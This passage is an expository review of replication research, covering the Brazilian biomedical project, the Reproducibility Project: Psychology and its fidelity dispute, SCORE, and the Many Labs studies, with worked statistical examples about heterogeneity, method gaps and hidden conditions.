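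If the three laboratories had instead found reductions of 18, 20 and 22 per cent, the average would still be 20, but the results would vary less than expected from sampling error, so the estimate of τ² would be zero. The prediction interval would shrink to about 14 to 26, and the original 50 per cent would fall well outside it. In the first example, the finding counted as replicated only because the laboratories' results disagreed. This is one reason the first criterion gave the highest replication rate in the Brazilian project, and the team warns that low agreement between replications raises that rate.

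The interval also depends on the multiplier. With only three laboratories, a cautious analyst might use 4.3 instead of 2, which would widen the first interval to about −51 to 91 and make it almost useless. The Initiative based its multiplier on the number of animals or batches of cells, and used the logarithm of the ratio of the group averages instead of percentages. When it tried a more cautious method, more experiments passed the prediction interval criterion, but far fewer combined results were significant.

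Replications of the same experiment often differed a good deal from each other. The difference between an original result and a replication was typically larger, at 1.21 times the difference between two replications. This ratio was 1.55 for the maze experiments and 1.12 for the MTT assay, though the MTT figure could easily be due to chance.

### Deviations from the laboratories' own protocols

After filling the gaps, each laboratory had a complete protocol that it had written largely by itself. Yet the coordinators recorded deviations from these protocols in 95 per cent of the replications, including 88 per cent of those using the MTT assay, 98 per cent of those using RT-PCR and all of those using the maze. Many were minor. On the scale from 1 to 5, the laboratories rated their deviations at 1.9 on average, and the committee rated them at 2.5.

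The laboratories most often attributed the deviations to the experiment itself, such as cells or animals not behaving as expected. They also commonly cited facilities, suppliers and regulatory requirements. They attributed fewer deviations to their own deliberate choices and errors. Covid-19 restrictions and late deliveries also caused problems throughout the project.

Some of these deviations, such as those caused by a late delivery, have nothing to do with gaps in the original articles. But if cells grow more slowly than the protocol assumes, the article may have left out something that the original team did to make them grow, or the new cells may be different. The coordinators told eLife that laboratories had found it hard to define their methods before they had worked with the cells or animals. If the coordinators ran the project again, they would probably let each laboratory do a pilot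 experiment before fixing the final protocol.

### A working definition of a sufficient description

If three laboratories fill the same gaps differently, they may still be testing the same thing, provided that their choices don't affect the result. We can use this condition to define a sufficient description exactly. The definition below is a working one, not an established standard.

Whether a description is sufficient depends on the claim, the class of competent readers, and the tolerance, which is how far the true effect may differ from that of the original procedure. The description is sufficient if every protocol those readers could reasonably write from it would, when carried out properly, show a true effect within that tolerance.

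Let P be the set of protocols that the readers could write, e(p) the true effect under protocol p, p₀ the original procedure and δ the tolerance. The description is sufficient if |e(p) − e(p₀)| ≤ δ for every p in P.

The claim being tested determines which effect to compare. A method description may be detailed enough to test whether a drug kills cells at all, but too vague to test whether it kills half of them within two days.

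The tolerance is the largest difference from the original procedure's true effect that would still leave the test fair. Suppose the drug's true effect under the original procedure is a reduction of 20 per cent, and three readings of the article lead to protocols with true effects of 5, 20 and 35 per cent. Two of the protocols then differ from the original by 15 percentage points. The description is insufficient if the tolerance is 10 points, but these three readings give no reason to reject the description if the tolerance is 20.

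How many protocols fit a description depends on who reads it. A cell biologist who reads "standard culture conditions" will set the incubator to 37 degrees Celsius, but a chemist might have to ask. Almost any description will do if the only readers are the people who ran the original experiment. Anyone who calls a description sufficient should therefore say which readers it is sufficient for.

The definition compares protocols by their true effects, not by the published number. If the original result was a fluke and the drug does nothing, every competent laboratory that follows a sufficient description will find no effect, apart from sampling error. So a replication can fail even when the description was sufficient. Three laboratories could also get matching results from an insufficient description that a fourth would read differently.

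*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would be diagnostic evidence about a claim from earlier research. Confidence in the claim should rise if the result agrees with it and fall if the result disagrees. The working definition also focuses on a fair test of a claim, but it applies to a written description instead of a study. A team can carry out a genuine replication from an insufficient description if it happens to fill the gaps well or gets the missing details from the original researchers.

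The two definitions also differ because researchers may not know which details affect the result. They accept a study as a replication based on what they currently believe matters, whereas the sufficiency of a description depends on what actually matters. The Brazilian committee could therefore judge a replication valid in good faith even if the laboratory had unknowingly filled a decisive gap incorrectly.

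### Counting the protocols

Even a short list of gaps allows many different protocols. If a description has ten gaps and each can reasonably be filled in three ways, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible protocols. Two laboratories that filled the gaps at random would almost never write the same one.

Most of the differences may be harmless, though. If only two of the gaps affect the result, say the density of the cells and how long the drug stays on them, only 3² = 9 cases matter. Each covers 6,561 protocols that differ in other ways but have the same true effect. Specifying those two details would then make the description sufficient, even with the other eight gaps left open.

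Two laboratories that chose at random among the three options for each of the two important gaps would agree on both one time in nine. Real laboratories share habits, so they would agree more often. If nine in ten laboratories would choose the usual option for each gap, and the rest would split evenly between the other two, a pair would agree on both about two times in three. But shared habits don't help laboratories match the original experiment if the original team did something unusual and left it out of the article. The new laboratories would then agree with each other but differ from the original.

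Finding out which gaps matter is difficult. If a protocol has ten gaps with three options each, a laboratory could start with one version and change one choice at a time, which would take 21 protocols instead of the 59,049 needed to test every combination. But it could miss a gap that matters only in combination with another. For example, cell density might make no difference on the first day but a large one on the third, when the dish is full. Three laboratories that each write one protocol can cover at most three of the nine combinations of density and day.

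### Why gaps can't account for all of the spread

The Brazilian laboratories wrote different protocols and got different results, but they also had different staff, animals and equipment, and sometimes different reagents. Some of their errors may also have gone unnoticed. Any of these could have made their results vary even if all three laboratories had followed the same complete protocol. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* cites earlier projects in which several laboratories followed identical protocols with animals or cell lines and still found significant differences between sites.

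The larger distance between the originals and the replications is also hard to interpret. If gaps were the only problem, and the original procedure were just one more reasonable reading of the article, the original result should usually be about as far from the replications as they are from each other. There is therefore probably another cause, and the team suggests publication bias, selective reporting and low statistical power. Some of the extra distance was to be expected because the team chose only significant results, which tend to be exaggerated. But a gap could also produce it, if the original authors took an unusual step and didn't report it.

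The team found that effects shrank somewhat more when articles reported their methods less well, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.13). Effects also shrank more in replications that the blind committee rated as further from the protocol (a correlation of 0.27, p = 0.009). The team calls its findings on such predictors tentative because it tested many, and some would look significant by chance. Neither correlation isolates the effect of gaps in the reported methods, because a complicated experiment is harder both to describe and to carry out.

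To separate the causes, researchers would need to have laboratories run the same experiment, randomly assigning some to fill the gaps themselves and the rest to follow one complete protocol. If τ² was 200 in the first group and 150 in the second, differences in how laboratories filled the gaps would account for roughly 50, a quarter of the heterogeneity. Differences in skill, animals, reagents and other conditions would account for the rest. This would work only with many laboratories, because estimates of τ² from two or three results are very imprecise. In the Brazilian project, all the laboratories filled the gaps themselves, and only nine of the 45 experiments had three valid replications.

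## Whether unfaithful methods explain the failed psychology replications

The Brazilian laboratories had to work from an article's text alone. The teams in the Reproducibility Project: Psychology could ask the original authors for materials and for comments on the new design, yet only about a third of their replications gave a significant result. Some critics argued that many teams had departed so far from the original methods that their failed replications were weak evidence about the original findings.

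### How the project rebuilt 100 studies

The project took its studies from the 488 articles in the 2008 issues of *Psychological Science*, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Learning, Memory, and Cognition*. To limit cherry-picking, the coordinators released only a few articles at a time, starting with the first 20 from each journal. Teams chose articles that matched their interests and expertise. The Open Science Collaboration explains that a team normally repeated the last experiment in an article, because the first was thought more likely to be a preliminary demonstration. The team also picked one key result in advance, and usually deferred to the original authors if they suggested a different one.

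Other project members, as well as the original authors, reviewed each team's protocol. Under the report template for the Open Science Collaboration's *Reproducibility Project*, teams could quote the method from the original article if they noted every exception. Before collecting data, they had to list known differences from the original study in sample, setting, procedure and analysis, and note whether earlier research gave any reason to expect those differences to matter.

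Original materials did not always survive. When one team repeated a study of memory and task switching, the original computer script and instructions were no longer available. The team reprogrammed the task from the article, asked the first author about anything still unclear, and ran it in German instead of Dutch.

The project made 158 of the 488 articles available to teams, and nobody claimed 47 of them. The coordinators had judged six of these infeasible because of time, resources, instruments, dependence on historical events or hard-to-reach samples. The other 41 often required special participants (such as macaques or people with autism), equipment such as eye trackers and brain scanners, or knowledge that few teams had. The Open Science Collaboration does not list missing materials among the reasons, although they had been a serious obstacle in cancer biology. Questionnaires are easier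 to copy than mouse strains, and the project had chosen its journals partly because many of their studies were cheap to repeat.

The 111 claimed articles led to 113 replications because teams replicated two of them twice. Thirteen replications missed the deadline because the teams lacked time or resources.

### Results of the 100 replications

Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result, but only 35 of those (36 per cent) were significant in the same direction when repeated. The replications had an average power of 92 per cent, so about 89 should have been significant if every original effect had been real and as large as reported. The average correlation fell from 0.403 to 0.197, or from about 16 per cent of shared variation to 4, which is almost exactly the drop in the earlier sleep example.

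Other measures gave somewhat higher rates. The replication teams judged that 39 of the 100 original results had replicated, and in 47 per cent of cases the original effect lay within the replication's 95 per cent confidence interval. When the Open Science Collaboration pooled each original study with its replication, 68 per cent of the combined effects were significant. But pooling does not correct the original results for publication bias, so any such bias raises that figure.

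Findings with stronger original evidence replicated more often. Of the original results with p below 0.001, 63 per cent were significant again, compared with two of the 11 with p above 0.04. In cognitive psychology 50 per cent of findings replicated, and in social psychology 25 per cent did. The replication team's expertise and its own rating of the quality of its work did very little to predict whether a finding would replicate. One would expect this pattern if chance and selective publication had exaggerated many of the original effects, though the Open Science Collaboration describes these comparisons as exploratory.

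### The argument from fidelity

Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, offered a different explanation. They argued roughly as follows:

1. Many of the replications departed from the original studies in ways that could change the result.
2. The replications that departed most were also the most likely to fail.
3. We therefore cannot infer from the failures that the original effects were weak or absent.

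Fidelity here means how closely a replication follows the features of the original that affect its result. Gilbert and colleagues gave six examples of low fidelity. In three, the participants came from a different population. One team used Italian participants to replicate a study of Americans' attitudes towards African Americans, another asked people who had never been to college to imagine a professor calling on them, and a third asked students who did not commute to choose between apartments with short and long drives to campus.

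In the other three, the procedure had changed. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, while the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another replication replaced a visual search task for young children with an easier task for older children. In the third, the original researchers had mailed a charity appeal to Koreans, and the replication sent 771,408 emails to people around the world, almost none of whom responded to any version of the appeal.

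Gilbert and colleagues estimated how many failures such departures might cause using data from the first Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories had repeated the same studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and found that, overall, only 65.5 per cent of the other laboratories' results fell within its confidence interval. By this benchmark, about 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original effect was real.

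Gilbert and colleagues then looked for evidence that the departures had biased the replications towards failure, rather than only adding random error. The project had asked the original authors whether they endorsed each replication protocol, and 69 per cent did. Replications with an endorsed protocol succeeded 59.7 per cent of the time, against 15.4 per cent for the rest. Gilbert and colleagues estimated that if all the protocols had been endorsed, the overall success rate would have been 58.6 per cent, with a confidence interval from 47.0 to 69.5 per cent. Since that interval includes 65.5 per cent, they concluded that the data were consistent with a high rate of reproducibility in psychology.

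### The reply

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016), in *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, agreed that differences in method and limited power both reduce replication rates, but disputed the examples. The original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six departures, and the study of racial attitudes had replicated successfully in Italy.

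They also rejected the Many Labs benchmark. When two Many Labs results disagreed, the one Gilbert and colleagues had labelled the replication was larger about half the time. In the Reproducibility Project, 83 per cent of the replications found a smaller effect than the original. Random differences between laboratories would scatter results in both directions, so they can't explain why most replications found smaller effects. The benchmark therefore supports the fidelity argument only if departures from the original methods systematically weakened the effects. The main evidence that they did is the comparison between endorsed and unendorsed protocols.

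That comparison is open to more than one reading, because a missing endorsement did not always mean that the original authors objected to the design. Anderson and colleagues report that the unendorsed group included 18 studies whose original authors had not responded and only 11 whose authors had voiced concerns. (These add up to 29, slightly fewer than the 31 per cent that Gilbert and colleagues' figure implies.)

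Authors may also have withheld endorsement because they doubted their own findings. This could produce nearly the same success rates that Gilbert and colleagues found, even if all the replications were equally faithful. Suppose that 50 of 100 original findings are solid and replicate 80 per cent of the time, while the other 50 are weak and replicate 10 per cent of the time. Suppose also that the original authors endorse the protocols for 48 of the solid findings and 21 of the weak ones. About 59 per cent of the 69 replications with endorsed protocols would then succeed, compared with about 15 per cent of the other 31.

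The calculation assumes that authors are very good at sensing which of their findings are weak, which we don't know. Anderson and colleagues point to prediction markets in which researchers bet on the outcomes of the replications. The traders could partly foresee the failures from a brief description of the original finding, so the original authors might have foreseen them too. Gilbert, King and colleagues answered in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment* that they had raised this possibility themselves, and that the project's records attributed authors' concerns to informed judgement, speculation or published evidence about the limits of the effect.

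#### Who should judge fidelity

Anderson and colleagues found almost no correlation between a replication's success and the project's rating of its similarity to the original (r = 0.015). But Gilbert and colleagues pointed out that the replicators had rated their own work. The team that replaced military service with a honeymoon had called its study "extremely similar" to the original.

Their most detailed example is a study in which white students at Stanford watched a video of four other Stanford students, one of them black, discussing the university's admissions policies. One of the white speakers made offensive remarks about affirmative action. Viewers looked longer at the black student when they believed that he could hear the remarks. The replication showed the same English video to students at the University of Amsterdam and did not find the effect. The original authors had expressed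 concerns about the plan. The replicators acknowledged that the cultural background was totally different, but they rated the two studies "virtually identical".

The same replicators also ran two versions at a small college in Massachusetts, one with the Stanford video and one with all references to Stanford edited out. The edited version came close to the original result, with p = 0.078 for the predicted interaction and p = 0.033 for the most important comparison within it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote that the study replicated once the differences were gone. That claim is too strong, because the interaction missed the usual threshold and this was one of several attempts. But they fairly complained that the project's headline figures included only the Amsterdam result.

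The original authors knew more about their method than the replicators did, but both groups of raters had their own work to defend. Anderson and colleagues suggested revising the unendorsed protocols until the original authors approved them and then rerunning the studies. Ebersole and colleagues later did this for ten studies in Many Labs 5.

#### How much the argument explains

Gilbert and colleagues were right that some of the replications were poor tests of the original claim. Their conclusion is harder to support, because about 40 per cent of the replications failed even when the original authors had endorsed the protocol in advance. Low fidelity can't easily account for those failures.

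The measure of success also hides much of the shrinkage, because it counts any replication whose result falls inside the original study's confidence interval, and small studies have wide intervals. For the sleep study of 47 students with r = 0.40, the interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.62. A replication that found r = 0.15 would count as a success, even though the shared variation had dropped from 16 per cent to about 2 per cent.

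Anderson and colleagues concluded that the project's data could be read optimistically or pessimistically, and that neither conclusion about reproducibility was yet warranted. Gilbert and colleagues argued that studies from three journals in two branches of psychology could not represent the whole field. If that is right, the sample also can't support Gilbert and colleagues' own suggestion that reproducibility is "quite high".

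### Sensitivity to context

A replication can follow the original procedure exactly and still fail if the effect depends on the time, the place or the people. In *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility*, Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016) asked whether this could explain some of the failures, and had psychologists rate how sensitive the topic of each of the 100 studies was to context. Van Bavel's example, quoted in the National Center for Science Education article *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can’t Prove Anything*, is that African Americans might react to an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace quite differently in Birmingham, Alabama, in the 1960s than in Atlanta in the 2000s. How people perceive the shapes and colours of abstract objects should vary much less.

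Studies with higher ratings were less likely to replicate. The correlation was −0.23 (p = 0.024), so the ratings accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in success.

Inbar, in *The association between “contextual dependence” and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, showed that the association came from the difference between social and cognitive psychology. The raters had judged social psychology much more sensitive to context, and only 28 per cent of its studies replicated, against 53 per cent in cognitive psychology, by the measure that Van Bavel and colleagues used. Within each field the correlation nearly vanished, to −0.08 in social psychology and −0.04 in cognitive psychology. Van Bavel and colleagues had checked whether the association differed between the two fields and found that it did not. Inbar objected that this was the wrong check, because the association would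 also not differ if neither field had one.

Inbar conceded that social psychology may replicate less well than cognitive psychology because it is more sensitive to context. But the two fields also differ in other ways, which the ratings can't separate from sensitivity to context. For example, cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under every condition, which gives their studies more power.

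The ratings of context sensitivity also describe a study's topic rather than how much its context changed. Racial attitudes are obviously sensitive to context, yet a study of them replicated after moving from America to Italy. To show that context caused a particular failure, researchers would have to identify what had changed and why the effect depended on it.

### When a hidden condition explains a failure

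After a failed replication, the original authors can always attribute the failure to some difference between the two studies. *The Impact of Complexity on Methods and Findings in Psychological Science* gives a general reason to take such differences seriously: in complex systems, causal relations tend to be weaker and vary more across contexts than the relations physicists study. But this reason applies to almost any psychological finding, so it can't explain why one replication failed and another succeeded.

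A hidden condition is a much better explanation if someone names it before seeing the result and can say what should happen when it changes. The objection to the Amsterdam study meets this standard reasonably well, because the original authors raised concerns in advance and the difference suggested a further test with American students. In the cancer project's Ewing's sarcoma dispute, by contrast, reviewers approved the protocol and questioned the cell lines only after the replication had failed. They may have been right, but they had made no prediction beforehand.

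We can put numbers on the difference. Suppose a reader thinks that a claim has an even chance of being true. A faithful replication would fail 10 per cent of the time if the claim is true and 95 per cent of the time if it is false. After a failure, the reader should lower the probability of the claim to

0.5 × 0.10 ÷ (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.10.

Now suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the new study lacked some unreported condition, and that without it the study would miss a true effect 95 per cent of the time. A true claim then fails to replicate with a probability of 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.44, and the same calculation gives the claim a probability of about 0.32 after a failure. The failure still counts against the claim, but less. If the reader is certain that a necessary condition was missing, a failure is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and the probability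 stays at 0.5.

At that point, no test can count against the claim. The defence also implies that a success in the same study would not have supported the claim. By Nosek and Errington's definition, the study would not count as a replication, because its outcome could not be evidence for or against the claim. Anyone who thinks this about a study should be able to say so before the results are known.

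If the effect depends on a condition that the original authors left out, their description was underspecified and their claim was broader than their evidence. The Open Science Collaboration similarly treats a failure to identify the necessary conditions as a sign of "incomplete theoretical understanding". The original authors can defend the finding by adding the condition, but this narrows their claim, and someone should test the new claim with the condition present and absent. Each time a proposed condition fails such a test, there is less reason to believe the next one.

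Some psychologists doubt that direct replication is possible. According to *Kinds of Replication*, they see replication mainly as a way to develop theory, and they prefer conceptual replications, which test the same theory with different measures, designs and participants. A theory that survives several such tests has broader support than one that rests on a single procedure. But when a conceptual replication fails, defenders of the first result can blame even more differences between the studies than when a direct replication fails, so it is a weak check on whether that result was sound.

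#### Stating the limits in advance

Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every empirical article should include a statement of its "constraints on generality". This statement would name the populations the authors expect the finding to apply to, and the features of the materials, procedure and setting they believe are necessary. In the Stanford study, the authors might have limited the claim to students with a personal stake in the admissions policy under discussion. They might also have said that they had no reason to think the time of day mattered. A team in Amsterdam would then have known that it needed a different video, and the original authors could not easily have blamed an afternoon session.

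The statement can be short and still fill some of the most important gaps. But it covers only the conditions its authors suspect matter, so an effect could still depend on something nobody thought to mention. Authors might also set the limits so narrowly that hardly any new study would qualify. Readers could at least see this when the article appears, and decide how much they care about a finding that applies to so few people.

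### Replication rates in the SCORE project

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports the largest set of replications discussed here. Researchers tested 274 claims from 164 papers that had appeared in 54 journals from 2009 to 2018. The work was part of Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme funded by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Other SCORE teams examined whether published results could be reproduced from the original data and code.

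Of the 274 claims, 151 (55 per cent) again had statistically significant results with the same pattern as the original. When Tyner and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, the rate was 49 per cent. Thirteen ways of measuring success gave rates from 29 to 75 per cent. Across 58 psychology papers, the rate by statistical significance was 49 per cent.

That is higher than the 36 per cent in the Reproducibility Project, but it doesn't show that psychology had become more reliable. The two projects drew on different journals and years, and SCORE's replications were large enough to detect weaker effects, with a median sample of 545 compared with 206 in the originals. The effects shrank at least as much as in the Reproducibility Project. The median correlation across all fields fell from 0.25 to 0.10, a loss of about 82 per cent of the shared variation.

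SCORE also handled fidelity differently. The teams used original materials where they could, and at least one original author reviewed the plan if willing. But SCORE told teams and reviewers to aim for a good-faith test of the claim, even if that meant changing the method. By this standard, the honeymoon scenario would be acceptable if the reviewers decided that it tested the same idea as the military one. Tyner and colleagues also published the deviations the teams identified, so readers can disagree with particular decisions. For about 40 per cent of the papers, teams tested the claims on existing data that the original researchers had not used, instead of running a new study. The success rates were similar, at 51 per cent for existing data and 48 per cent for new data.

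Tyner and colleagues randomly sampled 3,900 papers and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication, but teams started work on only 198 and completed 164. A replication counted as started once a team had begun to draft its preregistration, so some of the 34 unfinished attempts may have stopped before any data collection.

Teams finished replicating 58 of the 65 psychology papers they started on, but only 18 of 28 in sociology. Psychology's share rose from 24 per cent of the original sample to 35 per cent of the completed replications, while the shares of education and political science fell.

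Tyner and colleagues say the main source of selection was feasibility within limits on time and cost. For some papers, the project never found a team with the right expertise or resources, so the final replication rate describes only research that someone was able to repeat. Expensive studies might replicate better because their authors took more care, or worse because their samples were small. The completed replications can't settle this, but the project has put the available records of the unfinished attempts online, so others can check how far each one got.

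## What the Many Labs studies show about added detail

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology repeated nearly every study just once, so nobody could tell how a failed replication would have turned out with a better protocol or in another place. We can treat the Many Labs projects as experiments on that question, because each one repeated a set of findings many times and changed something between repetitions.

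| Project | What differed between the repetitions | Effects tested | Replicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many Labs 1 | Place, participants, online or in person | 13 | 10 |
| Many Labs 2 | Place, participants, online or in person | 28 | 15 |
| Many Labs 3 | Time in the academic semester | 10 | 3 |
| Many Labs 4 | Protocol written with or without expert advice | 1 | 0 |
| Many Labs 5 | Earlier or revised protocol | 10 | 0 with the earlier protocol, 2 with the revised one |

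Many Labs 3 tested neither place nor detail, so it adds little here.

### One script at many sites

In *Many Labs 1* and *Many Labs 2*, every site that tested a finding used the same script. *Many Labs 1* had 6,344 participants in 36 samples. In *Many Labs 2*, other researchers reviewed each protocol in advance, and about half of the 125 samples received it, or roughly 60 samples and 7,500 people per finding. Fifteen of the 28 findings in *Many Labs 2* were significant in the original direction, and 14 of them remained so at the study's much stricter threshold of p < 0.0001. With so many participants, even a correlation of 0.03 would usually reach ordinary significance, so the other 13 effects must have been tiny on average, absent, or in the wrong direction, at least as the scripts produced them.

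*Many Labs 2* concluded that the size of a result depended more on which effect a site was testing than on the site's participants or setting. Results for the same effect could still differ between sites, and a figure that Gilbert and colleagues took from Many Labs 1 suggests that they did. If two laboratories with equal sample sizes measure the same true effect, one result should fall inside the other's 95 per cent confidence interval about 83 per cent of the time. In Many Labs 1 this happened 65.5 per cent of the time. Unequal sample sizes could explain part of the shortfall, but some real differences between sites probably remained.

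Low heterogeneity is good evidence against one kind of hidden condition. Suppose that sleep and recall correlate at 0.40 when people take the test in the morning and not at all in the afternoon, and that nobody has noticed this. If a share q of the sites test in the morning, the true effects at the different sites have a standard deviation of

τ = 0.40 × √(q(1 − q)).

τ is 0.20 if half the sites test in the morning, and still 0.12 if only one in ten does. A project with dozens of sites would have a good chance of detecting variation that large. So if τ is close to zero, the effect probably doesn't depend strongly on anything that differed from site to site.

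But if every site tests in the afternoon, q and τ are both zero. The same happens if the script sets a two o'clock start for everyone. Every site would then miss the effect, and their results would agree. Their results would also agree if the effect were absent everywhere, so the low variation between sites for the 13 effects that failed to replicate in Many Labs 2 is hard to interpret.

A shared script also removes the gaps whose influence we want to measure. In the earlier example, ten gaps allowed 59,049 protocols. The Many Labs organizers choose one protocol and send it to every site. If the results agree, that one protocol gives consistent results across sites. Sites that had to fill the ten gaps themselves might still have disagreed, as the Brazilian laboratories did.

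### Advised and unadvised laboratories

Many Labs 4 came closer to testing whether gaps in published methods matter. It randomly assigned some laboratories to work from a published paper and others to follow a protocol with expert advice. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff (2019) explain in *Many Labs 4* that they wanted a well-supported finding whose replication might still require "tricks of the trade" unknown to outsiders.

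Many Labs 4 studied mortality salience, which means making people think about their own death. According to terror management theory, people protect themselves from this thought by holding more tightly to their worldview. In a 1994 experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, Americans who had reflected on their death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

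Twenty-one American laboratories took part, with more than 2,200 participants. About half the laboratories were told only which study to repeat and had to design the replication from the published method without consulting experts. The others followed a common procedure that included changes and informal tips from several of the original authors.

Neither group reproduced the effect. Across all laboratories, the two conditions differed by 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Klein and colleagues called this nearly the worst possible outcome, because advice can't improve the measurement of an effect that doesn't appear under any protocol. They added that if they had failed to capture the experts' skill even after long exchanges, that would itself be a problem, since researchers should ideally be able to repeat a study from the article and other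 available sources.

#### The dispute over exclusions

Soon after the preprint appeared, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, who had co-authored the 1994 experiment with others, objected that the team had not followed its own preregistration. As they read the plan, each laboratory needed at least 40 participants per condition, or 80 in total. When they kept only the studies that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the same direction as the original.

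Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, reanalysed the data under every combination of the disputed rules. Requiring at least 80 participants per laboratory left 14 of the 21 laboratories. Other rules limited the sample to white, American-born participants, or to those who also identified strongly with American culture, because the original authors thought the effect might appear only in these groups. Klein's team had also dropped 566 people whom some in-house laboratories had tested before the preregistration date, which Hoogeveen and colleagues considered wasteful. The rules gave 45 different samples of 224 to 2,225 people. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

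This makes the favourable result look fragile, but the reanalysis could not fully test the experts' strictest condition. When Hoogeveen and colleagues kept only participants with a strong American identity, 272 remained, all from the nine advised laboratories. The in-house laboratories had apparently not measured it. By a standard calculation, a comparison of two groups of 136 can reliably detect only a difference of about a third of a standard deviation or more, so a weaker effect in this subgroup could have been missed.

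One original author also objected to the timing, saying beforehand that they would not run the study between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. The team took steps to address this, but the data can't show what would have happened in a politically calmer year.

Later work on death reminders has had mixed results. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more unsuccessful experiments, with 101 participants in Norway and 784 Americans online. But *Registered Replication Report* confirmed a related finding across 22 laboratories and 3,447 participants. Reminders of death made death-related thoughts more accessible, which is a different outcome from defending one's worldview. The effect was stronger when there was no delay before the measurement. This detail of the procedure mattered, and the researchers could see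 that because there was an effect for the delay to weaken.

### Ten disputed designs, run twice

Many Labs 5 tested the claim that replications in the Reproducibility Project had failed because the teams ignored expert advice. In 11 of the project's studies, the original authors had raised concerns that the final design did not resolve, and only one of those studies had replicated. Ebersole and colleagues found enough laboratories to repeat ten of the 11.

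For each study, a team first rebuilt the earlier protocol from the files that the Reproducibility Project had shared. It then read the original authors' correspondence and wrote a revised protocol that addressed their concerns. A journal sent the revised protocol out for review, often to the original authors, or to other experts when those authors were unavailable or unwilling. The teams made every feasible change that the reviewers considered important, and the editor settled disagreements about feasibility. Some changes brought the study closer to the original, while others departed from it to suit new participants.

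Several laboratories then ran each protocol, except for two of the earlier protocols, which needed only one online sample. In half of the studies, the laboratories could randomly assign participants to one protocol or the other. In total, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The table gives the correlation from each protocol.

| Finding | Main change in the revised protocol | Original | First replication | Earlier protocol, rerun | Revised protocol |
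|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words about action raise output on a later test | Students in a laboratory instead of online workers | 0.38 | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Action goals make people more active in a later task | Scrambled sentences instead of word fragments | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| People look at someone whom a remark may offend | An introductory video on affirmative action | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
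| A broad or narrow focus changes how a hint affects judgement | Materials piloted at every site | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| People spot snakes faster than harmless animals | Frogs instead of caterpillars for comparison, younger children, larger screen | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Pressure to appear unbiased loosens the link between implicit and stated racial attitudes | American instead of Italian participants | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.16 |
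| Tempting fate seems to invite bad luck | Students at elite universities instead of online workers | 0.19 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Meeting people's emotional needs after a conflict helps them reconcile | A new story about the conflict | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Bargainers offer less to angry partners | No participants with psychology or economics experience, and no contact between them | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
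| Doubt about free will increases cheating | A rewriting task instead of a reading task | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| **Median** | | **0.37** | **0.11** | **0.04** | **0.05** |

The revised protocol gave the higher figure in seven of the ten studies, but chance alone would produce seven or more about 17 per cent of the time. Ebersole and colleagues estimated the average difference between the protocols at 0.002 in one analysis (confidence interval −0.04 to 0.04) and 0.014 in the other (−0.02 to 0.05). The typical original effect was about 0.33 larger than the one from the rerun protocol, and even an improvement of 0.05, the top of these intervals, would recover only about 15 per cent of that loss.

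Small samples can't explain the result either. If the new replications had been consistent with the original findings, about nine in ten should have been significant under each protocol. None was significant under the earlier protocol, and two were under the revised one. Of 111 results from individual sites in the Reproducibility Project and Many Labs 5, only four were at least as large as the original effect.

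Other psychologists had not expected the revisions to help much. Before the results were known, 31 of them bet on the outcomes in a prediction market. The market prices implied an average chance of success of 29 per cent for the earlier protocols and 30 per cent for the revised ones. However, the bets did not predict which studies would succeed.

Brian Nosek, one of the project's two organisers, directs the Center for Open Science, which had supported the criticised project. To limit bias, the team wrote the summary paper and had it reviewed before the organisers knew most of the results.

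### From a honeymoon to a lost apartment

The clearest sign that a revision helped comes from a study that Gilbert and colleagues had singled out. Shnabel and Nadler found that people were more willing to reconcile after a conflict when a message restored what the conflict had taken from them, such as a sense of power or acceptance. The Reproducibility Project had replaced the original scenario about military service with one about an employee who took two weeks' leave for a honeymoon.

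In the revised protocol, the main character was a recently unemployed college student. After a two-week visit to family, the student learned that a roommate had found someone who could commit to next year's rent, and that the student had to move out when the lease ended. The team wanted a story in which undergraduates could more easily imagine being the victim or the offender, so it developed this one in a pilot study with undergraduates.

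Eight laboratories then randomly assigned participants to one of the two stories. The honeymoon version gave a correlation of 0.02 among 1,361 people, and the roommate version gave 0.09 among 1,376. The difference was significant (p = 0.012), so Gilbert and colleagues may well have been right that the honeymoon was a poor substitute. But the roommate version's correlation was still far below the original 0.27. It accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation, compared with about 7 per cent in the original study.

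Even this improvement could be due to chance. If no revision had any effect, ten comparisons would still produce at least one p-value of 0.012 or less about 11 per cent of the time. Participants' answers to check questions also suggested that the messages had worked as intended in both versions, so it isn't clear why the new story should have produced a larger effect.

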